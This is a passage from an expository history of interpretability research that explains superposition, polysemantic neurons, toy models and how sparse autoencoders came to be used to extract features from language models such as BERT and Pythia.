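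Factor 322 responds to the opening of a biography. The words with high weights are names, dates of birth, family relations and careers, each of which could be a middle-level pattern. Factor 297 responds to repetition. One of its top passages contains the words "can't get you out of my head" twice, and another repeats a phrase about airline passengers three times. The repeated words have nothing in common, so the factor seems to represent repetition itself rather than any particular subject. Yun and colleagues suggest that BERT detects nearly identical vectors at different positions, but they leave the mechanism for future work.

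This progression from words to sentences to passages resembles the shift from shallow to semantic patterns that Geva and colleagues found in another transformer's neurons. The two studies used different methods and models, so their agreement makes it less likely that the dictionary produced this order.

It is harder to say how typical the displayed factors are. In the published version, Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they could show only a few, and to guard against cherry-picking they set up a website where readers can look at the others. But they did not ask independent judges to rate a random sample of factors, which Subramanian and colleagues had done for word vectors.

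They also did not compare against random directions. This matters especially for BERT, because Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that even random directions in BERT usually have coherent top sentences.

### Changing a factor inside the network

Yun and colleagues changed BERT's input by editing adjectives in sentences and masking words in passages, but they never changed a factor inside BERT. Their results therefore show which inputs activate a factor, but not whether BERT uses it.

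Goh and Zhang had each gone a step further in this respect, though on simpler material. Goh added atoms to a network's inner vector and looked at the face or caption the network produced. Zhang and colleagues added factors to word vectors, but they had no network to process the result, so they could only look up the nearest word.

A classifier can read information from a vector even if the network doesn't use it. BERT would have allowed a stricter test because it was trained to predict hidden words. One could take sentences where "left" is a verb, remove factor 30 from the vector for "left" in layer 4, and run the remaining eight layers as usual. If BERT relies on the factor, its predictions for nearby hidden words should fit "left" as a verb less well, and removing a component of the same size in a random direction should have a smaller effect. If the predictions stayed the same, BERT might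 have the same information elsewhere or might not need it for that sentence.

The same approach could test the whole dictionary by replacing each vector in a layer with the dictionary's reconstruction of it and measuring how much worse BERT becomes at filling in words. This would show whether BERT's predictions depend on the parts of the vectors that the factors leave out, which include at least 236 dimensions if there are only 532 factors.

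## How the superposition hypothesis joined the two lines

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed an explanation for polysemantic neurons that later connected them with sparse coding. They based it on a car detector in InceptionV1, a neuron in layer mixed4c, two layers before the cat-and-car neuron 4e:55. The detector responds to windows at the top of the region it covers and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads its signal over neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs.

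The network first detected cars separately from dogs, with a clean car neuron, and then mixed that neuron's signal with others. Since the mixing didn't come from a failure to separate the two, Olah and colleagues thought that polysemantic neurons were "in some sense, deliberate". They called the phenomenon superposition and suggested that it lets a network use fewer neurons. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can still distinguish them.

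One circuit is weak evidence for this. Olah and colleagues chose the example, and they did not report how many other clean neurons lead to mixed ones. They also did not test whether a later layer separates cars from dogs again, or whether the layer had more features to represent than neurons. Their explanation also depends on mixed signals being recoverable, which isn't obvious.

### Three directions in a plane

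The three atoms from the earlier sparse-coding example show how recovery can work. They are unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Suppose each atom is the direction of one feature, and a two-dimensional layer adds up the directions of the features that are present. The next layer then recovers each feature by taking the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction and applying ReLU.

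| Features present | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Two | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the other two readings should be zero but are −0.5. This false signal is called interference, and ReLU removes it because it is negative. With two features present, each halves the other's reading, and ReLU can't correct that. With all three present, the directions cancel out, so the layer's output is the same as when no features are present.

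Whether sharing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is independently present with probability p and has the value 1 when present. With sharing, the expected squared error summed over the three features is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If two features instead get a dimension each and the third is always read as absent, the expected error is p.

| Probability of each feature | Error when three features share | Error when one is dropped |
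|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.01 |

Sharing is slightly worse than dropping a feature when each feature is present half the time, but about 66 times better when each is present 1% of the time. Without the ReLU, a single feature being present would cause an error of 0.5, and dropping a feature would always be better than sharing.

If at most two features are present, only one code fits the vector, as in Goh's argument, but ReLU can't always recover it. In the earlier sparse-coding example, the code was (0.8, 0.3, 0) and the dot products were 0.65, −0.10 and −0.55. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero and so loses the weaker feature, whereas sparse coding can recover both features.

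The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.06 in magnitude. If 12 other features are present at full strength, their combined interference is typically about 0.2, and if 300 are present, it is about as large as the signal. The total number of features can therefore be very large, provided that few are present at once.

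Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, worked out how many features can be present at once for a readout of this kind, with a constant added before the ReLU. The readout only had to identify which features were present, not how strong they were. In a space with d dimensions and n suitably spread directions, it almost always succeeds for random combinations of up to roughly d/log n features. If it must succeed for every possible combination, the limit is roughly the square root of d. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the number of dimensions needed to recover any combination of k features grows almost with k² for a single linear map, but almost in proportion to k for methods that solve for a sparse code.

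### Superposition in small networks

These calculations show that a network could share dimensions, but not that training leads it to do so. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested this with small networks and artificial data. Each input x is a list of n feature values. A value is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

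h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and the network uses the same directions to read the features back. The vector b holds a constant for each feature. Training minimises

Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

over many inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance that the researchers assign to feature i.

In one experiment, the network had to fit five features of different importance into two dimensions. When the features were always present, it represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When Elhage and colleagues made the features 80% sparse, the network represented four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90% sparsity it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU never represented more features than they had dimensions.

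In a regular pentagon, a single feature of strength 1 gives its two neighbours a reading of 0.31 and the other two −0.81. ReLU alone would set the −0.81 to zero but leave the 0.31. The trained networks learned slightly negative constants b, which lower every reading before the ReLU and so remove small positive interference. The learned directions were also slightly longer, which compensated for the weakened signal.

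The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can represent only one feature, or it can represent them as +1 and −1, but then it cannot represent both at once. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature, training ten networks for each combination. The networks switched abruptly between these solutions at roughly the values that a calculation of the losses predicted. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind reported another solution for features that are important and often present, in which the network gives both features nearly the same direction and represents only their mixture.

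To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one and the sum runs over all features j, including i itself. For the three directions in a plane, this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, so three features share two dimensions equally. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions, including two thirds for triangles, one half for opposite pairs and two fifths for pentagons.

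None of these networks has polysemantic neurons in the strict sense. The middle layer has no nonlinear function, so its axes, like those of a word embedding, can be rotated without changing anything. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to that layer, features lined up with neurons. As the features became sparser, more neurons represented several features, and the same network could contain some neurons that represented one feature and others that represented several.

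They also tested whether networks can compute with shared neurons as well as store features in them. The networks had to output the absolute value of each feature, which could now be negative. Two neurons per feature are enough to compute this exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. When given 100 features that were sparse enough, networks of 40 neurons represented more than 40 of them and still gave useful approximations.

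Many of these neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Their strongest activations would nearly all come from the main feature, while weaker ones would come from a mix of features. Researchers had noticed the same pattern in language models, where the passages that activate a neuron most strongly often share a clear meaning that is missing from those that activate it weakly.

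Computing new features seems to need more neurons than storing existing ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a proof about networks that must be able to perform any task in a certain family, such as computing any chosen list of ANDs between pairs of features. With fixed depth and numerical precision, such a network of width m can produce at most about m²/log m outputs. A layer of the same width can store exponentially many sparse features.

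### From small networks to real ones

Several groups, including researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, reproduced the main results, so there is little doubt about how the small networks behave. It's less clear how much we can learn from them about language models. Elhage and colleagues made the features themselves, chose how sparse and important each one was, and trained the networks only to reproduce the features or compute a simple function of each. In a language model, the features, their sparsity and importance, and what the network computes from them are all unknown.

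Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to occur in real models, but were much less sure about the geometric shapes. Their main argument was that the toy networks behave in ways consistent with what researchers had seen in real neurons. This gives the superposition hypothesis some support, but other explanations also predict polysemantic neurons.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, made the test more realistic by using features that occur together as they do in real text. They trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage, so each column of W was a vector for a word.

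Prieto and colleagues found that interference can be useful when features are related. "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same passage, and their directions partly agree. When "December" is present, the reading for "Christmas" therefore rises, which is usually right. The directions for the 12 months formed a circle, and words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were clear in a network with 200 dimensions and weaker in one with 800, but training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, restored them. Researchers had seen similar circles and clusters in language models, and the toy networks with independent features did not explain them.

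An experiment with 12 artificial features, each correlated with its neighbours in a cycle, shows when a network uses each strategy. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, so that correlated features supported each other. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs and used ReLU to remove the interference. With 12, it gave each feature its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues had found that correlated features sometimes lie close together, but Prieto and colleagues show that this can play a major part in how a network compresses realistic data.

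*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) looks for signs of superposition in how much language models improve as they get wider. In its toy networks, changing the weight decay changes how many features share dimensions. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, when nearly all features share dimensions, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the network's width, because the average squared overlap between random directions is also 1/m. In open language models, the corresponding part of the error fell as m to the power −0.91, which is close to the prediction. But the analysis treats each word or piece of a word as one feature and examines only the matrix that turns the model's last vector into predictions, so it doesn't show what happens in the feed-forward layers, where the polysemantic neurons are.

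### What "superposition" means

The word "superposition" has changed its meaning, so studies that support different claims can seem to support the same one. For Arora and colleagues in 2016, it meant only that a word's vector is a weighted sum of sense vectors. This could be true even if the language had only 300 senses, each with its own perpendicular direction in a 300-dimensional embedding. *Zoom In* uses the word for spreading a feature over several neurons, presumably to make room for more features. Elhage and colleagues use it only when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Their formal test is whether the matrix WᵀW can be inverted, which is impossible if there are more features than dimensions.

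Prieto and colleagues add a condition about recovery. For a set of features to be in superposition, each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other's, and some decoder must be able to recover all the features to within a chosen error. Without the recovery condition, one could draw any number of overlapping directions in a space and call them features.

Arora's dictionary of about 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions would fit the narrower meaning of superposition if the atoms were features that the embedding represents. But the researchers chose the number of atoms, and evidence that a word's vector is a sum of its senses does not show how many features the whole embedding contains.

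Superposition is also different from polysemanticity, although people often use the terms interchangeably. In the blog post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Chan treats polysemanticity as an observation about neurons and superposition as one possible explanation of it. Chan quotes a glossary by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, which points out that superposition implies polysemanticity but not the reverse. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, but a layer can have such neurons even if it has at least as many neurons as features.

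### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Neurons can look polysemantic even when a layer has as many dimensions as features. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents one feature by the direction (1, 0.5) and another by (0.5, 1). Neither direction lines up with a single neuron, so each neuron responds to both features. If the features have strengths a and b, the neurons have the values a + 0.5b and 0.5a + b. Because WᵀW can be inverted, solving these two equations recovers a and b exactly.

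The nonlinear function creates some pressure for a network to line them up, but Chan notes that this pressure may be weak when features are rare. If two features rarely occur together, confusing them rarely causes an error.

Chan also gives an example where the problem may lie in our choice of features. To multiply x by y, a network can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

and approximate the two squares with ReLU neurons. Some of these neurons respond when either x or y is large. They look polysemantic to someone who expects separate neurons for x and y, but each has a single meaning if x + y and x − y are the features.

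Anthropic researchers found another cause of polysemanticity when they tried to build models with neurons that each had a single meaning. They forced the activations to be very sparse, in some models allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Towards Monosemanticity*, using the example of a single neuron that is either on or off.

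The text contains one of four features, A, B, C or D, with equal probability, and each is always followed by a different word. If the neuron is active only for A, the model predicts the next word perfectly a quarter of the time. In the remaining cases three words are equally likely, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active for either A or B, the model can always narrow the next word to two equally likely options. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

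The network in this example has too few neurons, as in the superposition hypothesis, but A and B produce exactly the same activation, so no later layer can tell them apart. With superposition, each feature has its own direction and can be recovered if few others are present. The result also depends on the loss function. If the model were trained on the squared error of its predicted probabilities, both arrangements would have the same loss, 0.5. Language models normally train on the logarithmic loss, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not make all their neurons monosemantic.

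A neuron can also come to represent several features by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Because training starts from random weights, two features may both begin with a strong connection to the same neuron. Training can then strengthen both connections instead of separating the features. As a rough illustration, if 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, we would expect about five pairs to share a neuron.

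Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons and penalties that encourage sparse activations can both produce this effect. It should be strongest when the two features never occur together, because sharing a neuron then doesn't hurt the network's performance. In a comment on *Toy Models of Superposition*, Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer describe related experiments in which changing the starting weights and the training method made toy networks with enough neurons fully monosemantic.

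Accidental sharing could also explain the car circuit. The network already had a neuron that responded only to cars, so Olah and colleagues took the mixing of cars with dogs as a sign that the network benefits from it. But the car neuron may have started with strong connections to several neurons that later became dog neurons, and there may have been no training pressure to remove those connections.

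Ambiguous words make polysemanticity harder to measure in language models. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and loans seems to respond to unrelated things, but it may only detect the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that common measures don't separate neurons that detect one ambiguous word from neurons that respond to several concepts, because they don't check whether the texts that activate a neuron share a word. Some apparent polysemanticity may therefore come from the ambiguity of English words.

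According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. Chan thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial share of polysemanticity, which seems reasonable for language models because they store information about a very large number of rare things. But counting polysemantic neurons can't show how large that share is. Finding readable atoms can't either, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even when there is no superposition.

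### How much the two lines influenced each other

The equation h = Wx in the toy networks has the same form as x = Da in sparse coding. The columns of W correspond to the atoms, and the feature values to the code. Elhage and colleagues therefore described the search for features in superposition as a fairly standard sparse-coding problem. They also pointed out that superposition can occur in a word embedding, which has no neurons in the strict sense. A method for splitting word vectors could therefore also work for polysemantic neurons.

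In their history of the idea, Elhage and colleagues cite Arora and colleagues as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of. They say Gabriel Goh extended the idea to other kinds of embedding and explored it in more detail. They describe the study of polysemantic neurons as happening "in parallel with this". In their account, researchers first supposed that the combined activity of other neurons shows which meaning of a polysemantic neuron applies, and this line of thought became the superposition hypothesis. The published record therefore does not establish that the work on word senses led to the hypothesis.

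Researchers could have reached the superposition hypothesis from any of several directions without reading about word embeddings. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of polysemantic neurons in machine learning to the multifaceted neurons that Nguyen and colleagues described in 2016, and the wider interest in it to *Feature Visualization*. Neuroscientists had already studied biological neurons that respond to combinations of things, a property they call mixed selectivity. *Scaling Monosemanticity* links superposition to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries.

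The two groups were in contact before 2022. Goh had used k-SVD on the inner vectors of networks in 2016, and co-wrote *Zoom In* four years later. Olah and colleagues credit Goh with extending their early attempts to explain neurons through their weights, and with finding the first of the recurring circuit patterns they call motifs. They also thank Bruno Olshausen for comments and support. Olshausen had introduced sparse coding for images in 1996 and later worked on the dictionary for BERT in 2021. He directs the Redwood Center for Neuroscience in Berkeley, where they had presented their ideas informally before publication.

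Goh worked in both lines, so at least one author of *Zoom In* had probably thought about a vector holding more features than dimensions. But an acknowledgement does not record what Olshausen said, and the list of contributions does not credit Goh with the idea of superposition. The clearest documented link came later, when Elhage and colleagues cited the word-embedding research and presented sparse coding as a possible solution. By 2026, Ivanitskiy and colleagues were citing Arora, Goh and *Zoom In* together as earlier work on the same subject.

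## From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

In 2021, Yun and colleagues learned a dictionary for BERT that probably had fewer atoms than BERT's vectors have dimensions. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic learned one with 131,072 atoms for a layer of 512 neurons. The superposition hypothesis gave them a reason to look for more atoms than dimensions, and sparse autoencoders reduced the computation enough to do this with billions of vectors.

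### Three remedies for superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues suggested three ways to obtain a complete list of a model's features. They wanted such a list partly for safety, because it might let researchers show that a model contains no mechanism of a certain kind, such as one for deceiving people.

One remedy is to train models without superposition. In the toy networks, an L1 penalty on the hidden layer achieves this, although the loss goes up. Elhage and colleagues expected removing superposition to hurt performance much more in a language model, which has to represent many rare things. They thought it might hurt less in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some blocks of neurons on each input. If neurons for German text use no computing time on French text, there is less to gain from using the same neurons for both languages.

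Another is to train the model as usual and look for an overcomplete set of directions afterwards. If the rows of a matrix H are activation vectors, the task is to find matrices A and B such that

H ≈ AB,

where A is sparse and each row of B is a direction. This is the sparse coding equation x = Da for many vectors at once.

The last approach combines the other two. Training already produces roughly the amount of superposition that minimises the loss, so reducing it slightly should barely increase the loss, and the remaining features might then be easier to find.

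Anthropic pursued all three approaches. The first failed because even models with very sparse activations still had neurons with several meanings. Most later work followed the second.

### A first test on artificial data

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried the second remedy within months. They described the results in an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). According to *Position* (2025), researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders on images by 2011, and SPINE had applied one to word vectors in 2017. The team wanted to know whether such a simple network could recover directions in superposition.

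They began with artificial data built from known directions. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made each data vector by adding up about five of them with random positive strengths. Some directions occurred more often than others, and some tended to occur together. To score a dictionary, they found the learned atom closest to each true direction and averaged the cosine similarities. A score of 1 means the autoencoder found every true direction exactly.

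The autoencoder recovered nearly all the directions, which surprised the team. They had thought it might reconstruct the data well using the wrong atoms, and this did happen when the L1 penalty was too weak. With a suitable number of atoms, any penalty weight between about 0.03 and 0.3 worked. With a suitable penalty, the dictionary could have up to eight times as many atoms as true directions.

The team next studied a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters, which they had trained on Wikipedia. Its true features were unknown, so they needed indirect signs that a dictionary was the right size. On the artificial data, for example, units that never became active appeared only when the dictionary had more atoms than there were true directions. In the transformer's feed-forward layers, no such units appeared even in the largest dictionaries. Taken at face value, this meant that the model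 had more than 100,000 features, although its layers pass on vectors of only 256 numbers.

Sharkey later regretted publishing that figure, because people took it more seriously than the team had intended. He also suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. In early 2023 the same team of Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried a much smaller transformer, with 64 neurons in each feed-forward layer. Their *Minor sparse coding update* reported results much closer to those for artificial data. The team estimated very tentatively that one layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label. One of these features responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr".

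### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Bricken and colleagues give the equations in the form that many later studies adapted. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a code f:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ).

The decoder turns the code back into an approximation of x:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Training minimises the average over many vectors of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The columns of W_d are the atoms, so W_d has the same role as D in sparse coding, and f has the role of a. The vector b_d represents a typical activation vector. The encoder subtracts it and the decoder adds it back, so the atoms only have to describe how x differs from it. The vector bₑ contains a constant for each hidden unit, and a negative constant keeps the unit off unless its input is strong enough. Since ReLU leaves no negative values, the L1 penalty is the sum of the entries of f, multiplied by λ. As in sparse coding,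 training has to limit the length of the atoms, and here it fixes each atom's length at one.

SPINE had the same basic layout but used other sparsity losses instead of the L1 penalty.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simpler version in which the encoder and decoder share one matrix M:

c = ReLU(Mx + b) and x̂ = Mᵀc.

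Each row of M is then both the direction that detects a feature and the atom that represents it. This halves the memory needed and leaves only one direction to interpret for each feature. Bricken and colleagues kept the encoder and decoder matrices separate because they found that, when several atoms were similar, the trained encoder's directions for them were further apart than the atoms themselves, which helped to distinguish them. In a replication published as a comment on their paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a unit's encoder direction and its atom.

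### One pass instead of a search

All these methods learn a dictionary that reconstructs vectors from a few atoms, but they find the codes differently. FISTA takes many small steps for every vector. k-SVD often uses a greedy search called matching pursuit, which picks the atom with the largest dot product, subtracts that atom's contribution from the vector, and repeats on what is left. A sparse autoencoder computes the code in one pass by multiplying the vector by a matrix and applying ReLU.

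The earlier example with three atoms in a plane shows what is lost when the autoencoder computes the code in a single pass. The target was (0.65, 0.26) and the true code was (0.8, 0.3, 0). Suppose that the encoder uses the atoms themselves as its directions and that all its constants are zero.

| Method | Code | Length of the error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 search with λ = 0.05 | (0.7, 0.2, 0) | 0.10 |
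| Matching pursuit, two steps | (0.65, 0.225, 0) | 0.13 |
| Single pass | (0.65, 0, 0) | 0.26 |

The single pass misses the second atom because the vector's dot product with it is −0.10, which ReLU sets to zero. Matching pursuit first subtracts 0.65 times the first atom, which raises the dot product with the second atom to 0.225.

Training can improve the encoder's weights and constants, but it can't remove the problem entirely. If at most two atoms are present, the correct coefficient for the first atom is

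ReLU(x₁ + 0.577|x₂|),

where x₁ and x₂ are the two coordinates of the vector. A unit in the encoder can only apply ReLU to a weighted sum plus a constant, so it can't compute the absolute value of x₂. One more layer would be enough, because two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

k-SVD alternates between finding codes and updating atoms, while gradient descent adjusts an autoencoder's encoder and decoder together after each batch. Both methods can end up with atoms that few or no vectors use, and the remedy is to replace them with examples that the dictionary represents badly. Bricken and colleagues checked for inactive units at four points early in training and reset each one to match a randomly chosen input, favouring inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

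The single pass matters most when there is a lot of data. A word embedding has one vector per word, so the whole dataset may be 30,000 or 70,000 vectors. A transformer produces a new vector at every position of every text, so its dataset has no fixed size. Templeton needed a few hours on 32 processors to find FISTA codes for 30,000 words. If it took three hours, 8 billion vectors would take about 90 years at the same speed. Graphics cards would shorten this greatly, but a search would still take many steps for each vector.

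### Dictionaries for Pythia

Cunningham and colleagues, whose project Sharkey supervised, worked with two small open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They mainly studied the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, with each layer adding its output to it. This vector has 512 dimensions in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. Training each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million vectors took less than an hour on one graphics card. Their dictionaries ranged from half as many atoms as dimensions to eight times as many, and the main comparison used twice as many.

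To rate the atoms, they used OpenAI's procedure for explaining neurons. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, and GPT-3.5 used them to predict the activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The first five atoms from one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The atom that scored 0.55 responded to words beginning with "w", and the one that scored −0.11 supposedly responded to actions.

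On average, the atoms scored much higher than the stream's own coordinates, random directions and principal components. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are distributed very differently from a bell curve, came closest. The atoms' advantage was largest in the early layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the atoms were hardly better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later layers may represent things that are more complex, or that are easier to recognise from their effect on the output. GPT-4 was not shown those effects.

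The coordinates did no better than random directions, as expected, because the vector had not passed through a nonlinear function. A comparison with true neurons requires a feed-forward layer. In that layer, many dictionary atoms were easier to explain than the neurons, but many others never became active. When the dictionary had twice as many atoms as there were neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active enough to score, so those atoms did not form an overcomplete set.

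Dictionaries with fewer atoms than dimensions were about as easy to interpret as larger ones, though they reconstructed the vectors less accurately. Interpretable atoms therefore don't require an overcomplete dictionary, so they are weak evidence that the model has more features than dimensions.

Cunningham and colleagues also changed the codes inside the model, as Goh had done with faces and captions. They used sentences in which the model has to predict a name, such as one where Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone. They ran the model on the sentence and on a copy with a different name in place of "Bob". Then they moved selected units from their values in the original, cⱼ, to their values in the copy, c̄ⱼ:

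x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) dⱼ,

where dⱼ is the atom for unit j and the sum covers only the selected units. The rest of the model then processed x′ as usual. Changing a few units brought the predictions close to those for the copy, and the same shift took more principal components. An autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the sparsity seems to matter.

In another test, they removed a unit that responded to apostrophes. This mainly made the model less likely to predict the "s" in words like "let's". They had chosen this unit because it was easy to study, so the test doesn't show how well a typical unit would do.

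The dictionaries also left out information that the model uses. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the vectors in one layer of Pythia-70M with a dictionary's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely options.

### A dictionary for one layer of neurons

Bricken and colleagues published their results a few weeks later, in October 2023. They used a simpler model and far more data. Their transformer had a single layer with 512 feed-forward neurons, and they trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They then trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from those neurons. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 atoms, and the one they examined most closely had 4,096.

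One reason for choosing a one-layer model was that a unit's effect on the predictions can be read almost directly from the weights. The autoencoder's training does not use these effects, so they can serve as a check on what a unit appears to mean.

For the main comparison, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated a total of 162 units and neurons without being told which were which. Earlier ratings at Anthropic had relied mainly on the strongest activations, but Jermyn saw examples from the whole activation range. The ratings took account of how specific the proposed meaning was, how well the examples fitted it, and whether the effects on the next token made sense.

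The maximum score was 14. The median score was 12 for the autoencoder's units and 0 for the neurons, so Jermyn could not suggest a meaning for a typical neuron. The gap is much larger than the one Ye and colleagues later found in Gemma 2 2B, where a judge could interpret about as many neurons as autoencoder units. Ye and colleagues used a far larger model and looked only at the strongest activations, which tend to make neurons look clearer. The Anthropic result also comes from one person's ratings, and the blinding may have been imperfect, since Ye's judge could usually recognise a neuron from its pattern of activation.

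An automatic test gave a smaller difference in the same direction. Anthropic's Claude wrote an explanation of each unit or neuron, then predicted which tokens that unit or neuron would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for the units and 58% for the neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bricken and colleagues studied in more detail a few units whose meanings a program could check. One responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the unit was active. That share was 25% when the unit was barely active and 98% at high activations. Setting the unit to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When the researchers held such units at a high value while the model wrote, the text matched the units' supposed meanings. No single neuron matched the Arabic unit, and the closest responded to a mixture of languages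 other than English.

They also tested the whole dictionary, which Yun and colleagues had not done on BERT, by replacing all the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. With 4,096 atoms, the reconstructions preserved 79% of the improvement that the layer normally provides. One dictionary with 131,072 atoms and a weak penalty preserved 94.5%. The researchers regard such percentages as overestimates because they compare against a model that has lost the layer completely and had no chance to adapt.

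### Why choose the weaker method?

Bricken and colleagues called the sparse autoencoder a "weak dictionary learning algorithm". They had tried several classic methods and gave two reasons for not using them.

Their first reason was scale. They found that training on more vectors made the units sharper and easier to interpret, and some of the things a language model represents occur so rarely that a small sample would miss them.

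The other was a worry that iterative methods might be "too strong". A search that takes hundreds of steps might recover features from an activation vector that the model itself cannot recover. Those features would be present in the vector but play no part in the model's behaviour. An encoder with one matrix and one ReLU does about as much computation as the first half of a feed-forward layer, so the model could probably recover any feature that the encoder can.

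This argument is plausible for a model with one layer. In a deep model, it could also count against the autoencoder, because several layers follow most activation vectors. Together, those layers might carry out a few steps of a search, such as using one feature to correct the estimate of another. A single-pass encoder would miss features that only such a process can recover. The argument also covers only which features the model could use. To find out which ones it does use, researchers still have to change the units and look at the effects.

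Scaling up sparse autoencoders soon became an engineering problem. Bricken and colleagues calculated that a dictionary with 100 atoms per neuron would need about 20 billion parameters for a layer of 10,000 neurons, and thought that training it might take more compute than training the model itself. OpenAI researchers later trained an autoencoder with 16 million hidden units on activations from GPT-4. They replaced the L1 penalty with a TopK rule, which brought back k-SVD's fixed limit on the number of atoms used for each input.

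### What the researchers credit

Bricken and colleagues place their work in a tradition that began with word embeddings. They cite Faruqui and Arora for finding linear structure in word vectors with sparse coding, Subramanian for using a sparse autoencoder, Zhang for using dictionary learning, and Panigrahi and colleagues for using a topic model. For transformers, they cite Yun's dictionary for BERT.

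Anthropic's researchers credit Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on dictionary learning, and especially on sparse autoencoders, when Anthropic was still exploring these as one of several approaches. Cunningham and colleagues also describe their work as building on Sharkey's and as similar to Yun's. They trace the mathematics to Olshausen and Field but cite none of the word-vector studies.

Adly Templeton connects the two fields more directly. Templeton wrote the 2020 paper on word equations as a student and three years later was one of the five core contributors to the Anthropic paper. The 2020 paper discusses Faruqui, Subramanian, Zhang and Panigrahi, all of whom the Anthropic paper also cites. At Anthropic, Templeton helped scale up the experiments and develop the method for resetting inactive units, but the list of contributions credits Trenton Bricken with first implementing sparse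 autoencoders there and arguing for their use. The overlap shows that the team knew the word-embedding research, but not that the idea of using an autoencoder came from it.

### The return of k-SVD

In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) returned to the older algorithm to test whether it could find better dictionaries than autoencoders had. Finding the best sparse code is NP-hard, so it was unclear whether one pass through a simple encoder would come close to it.

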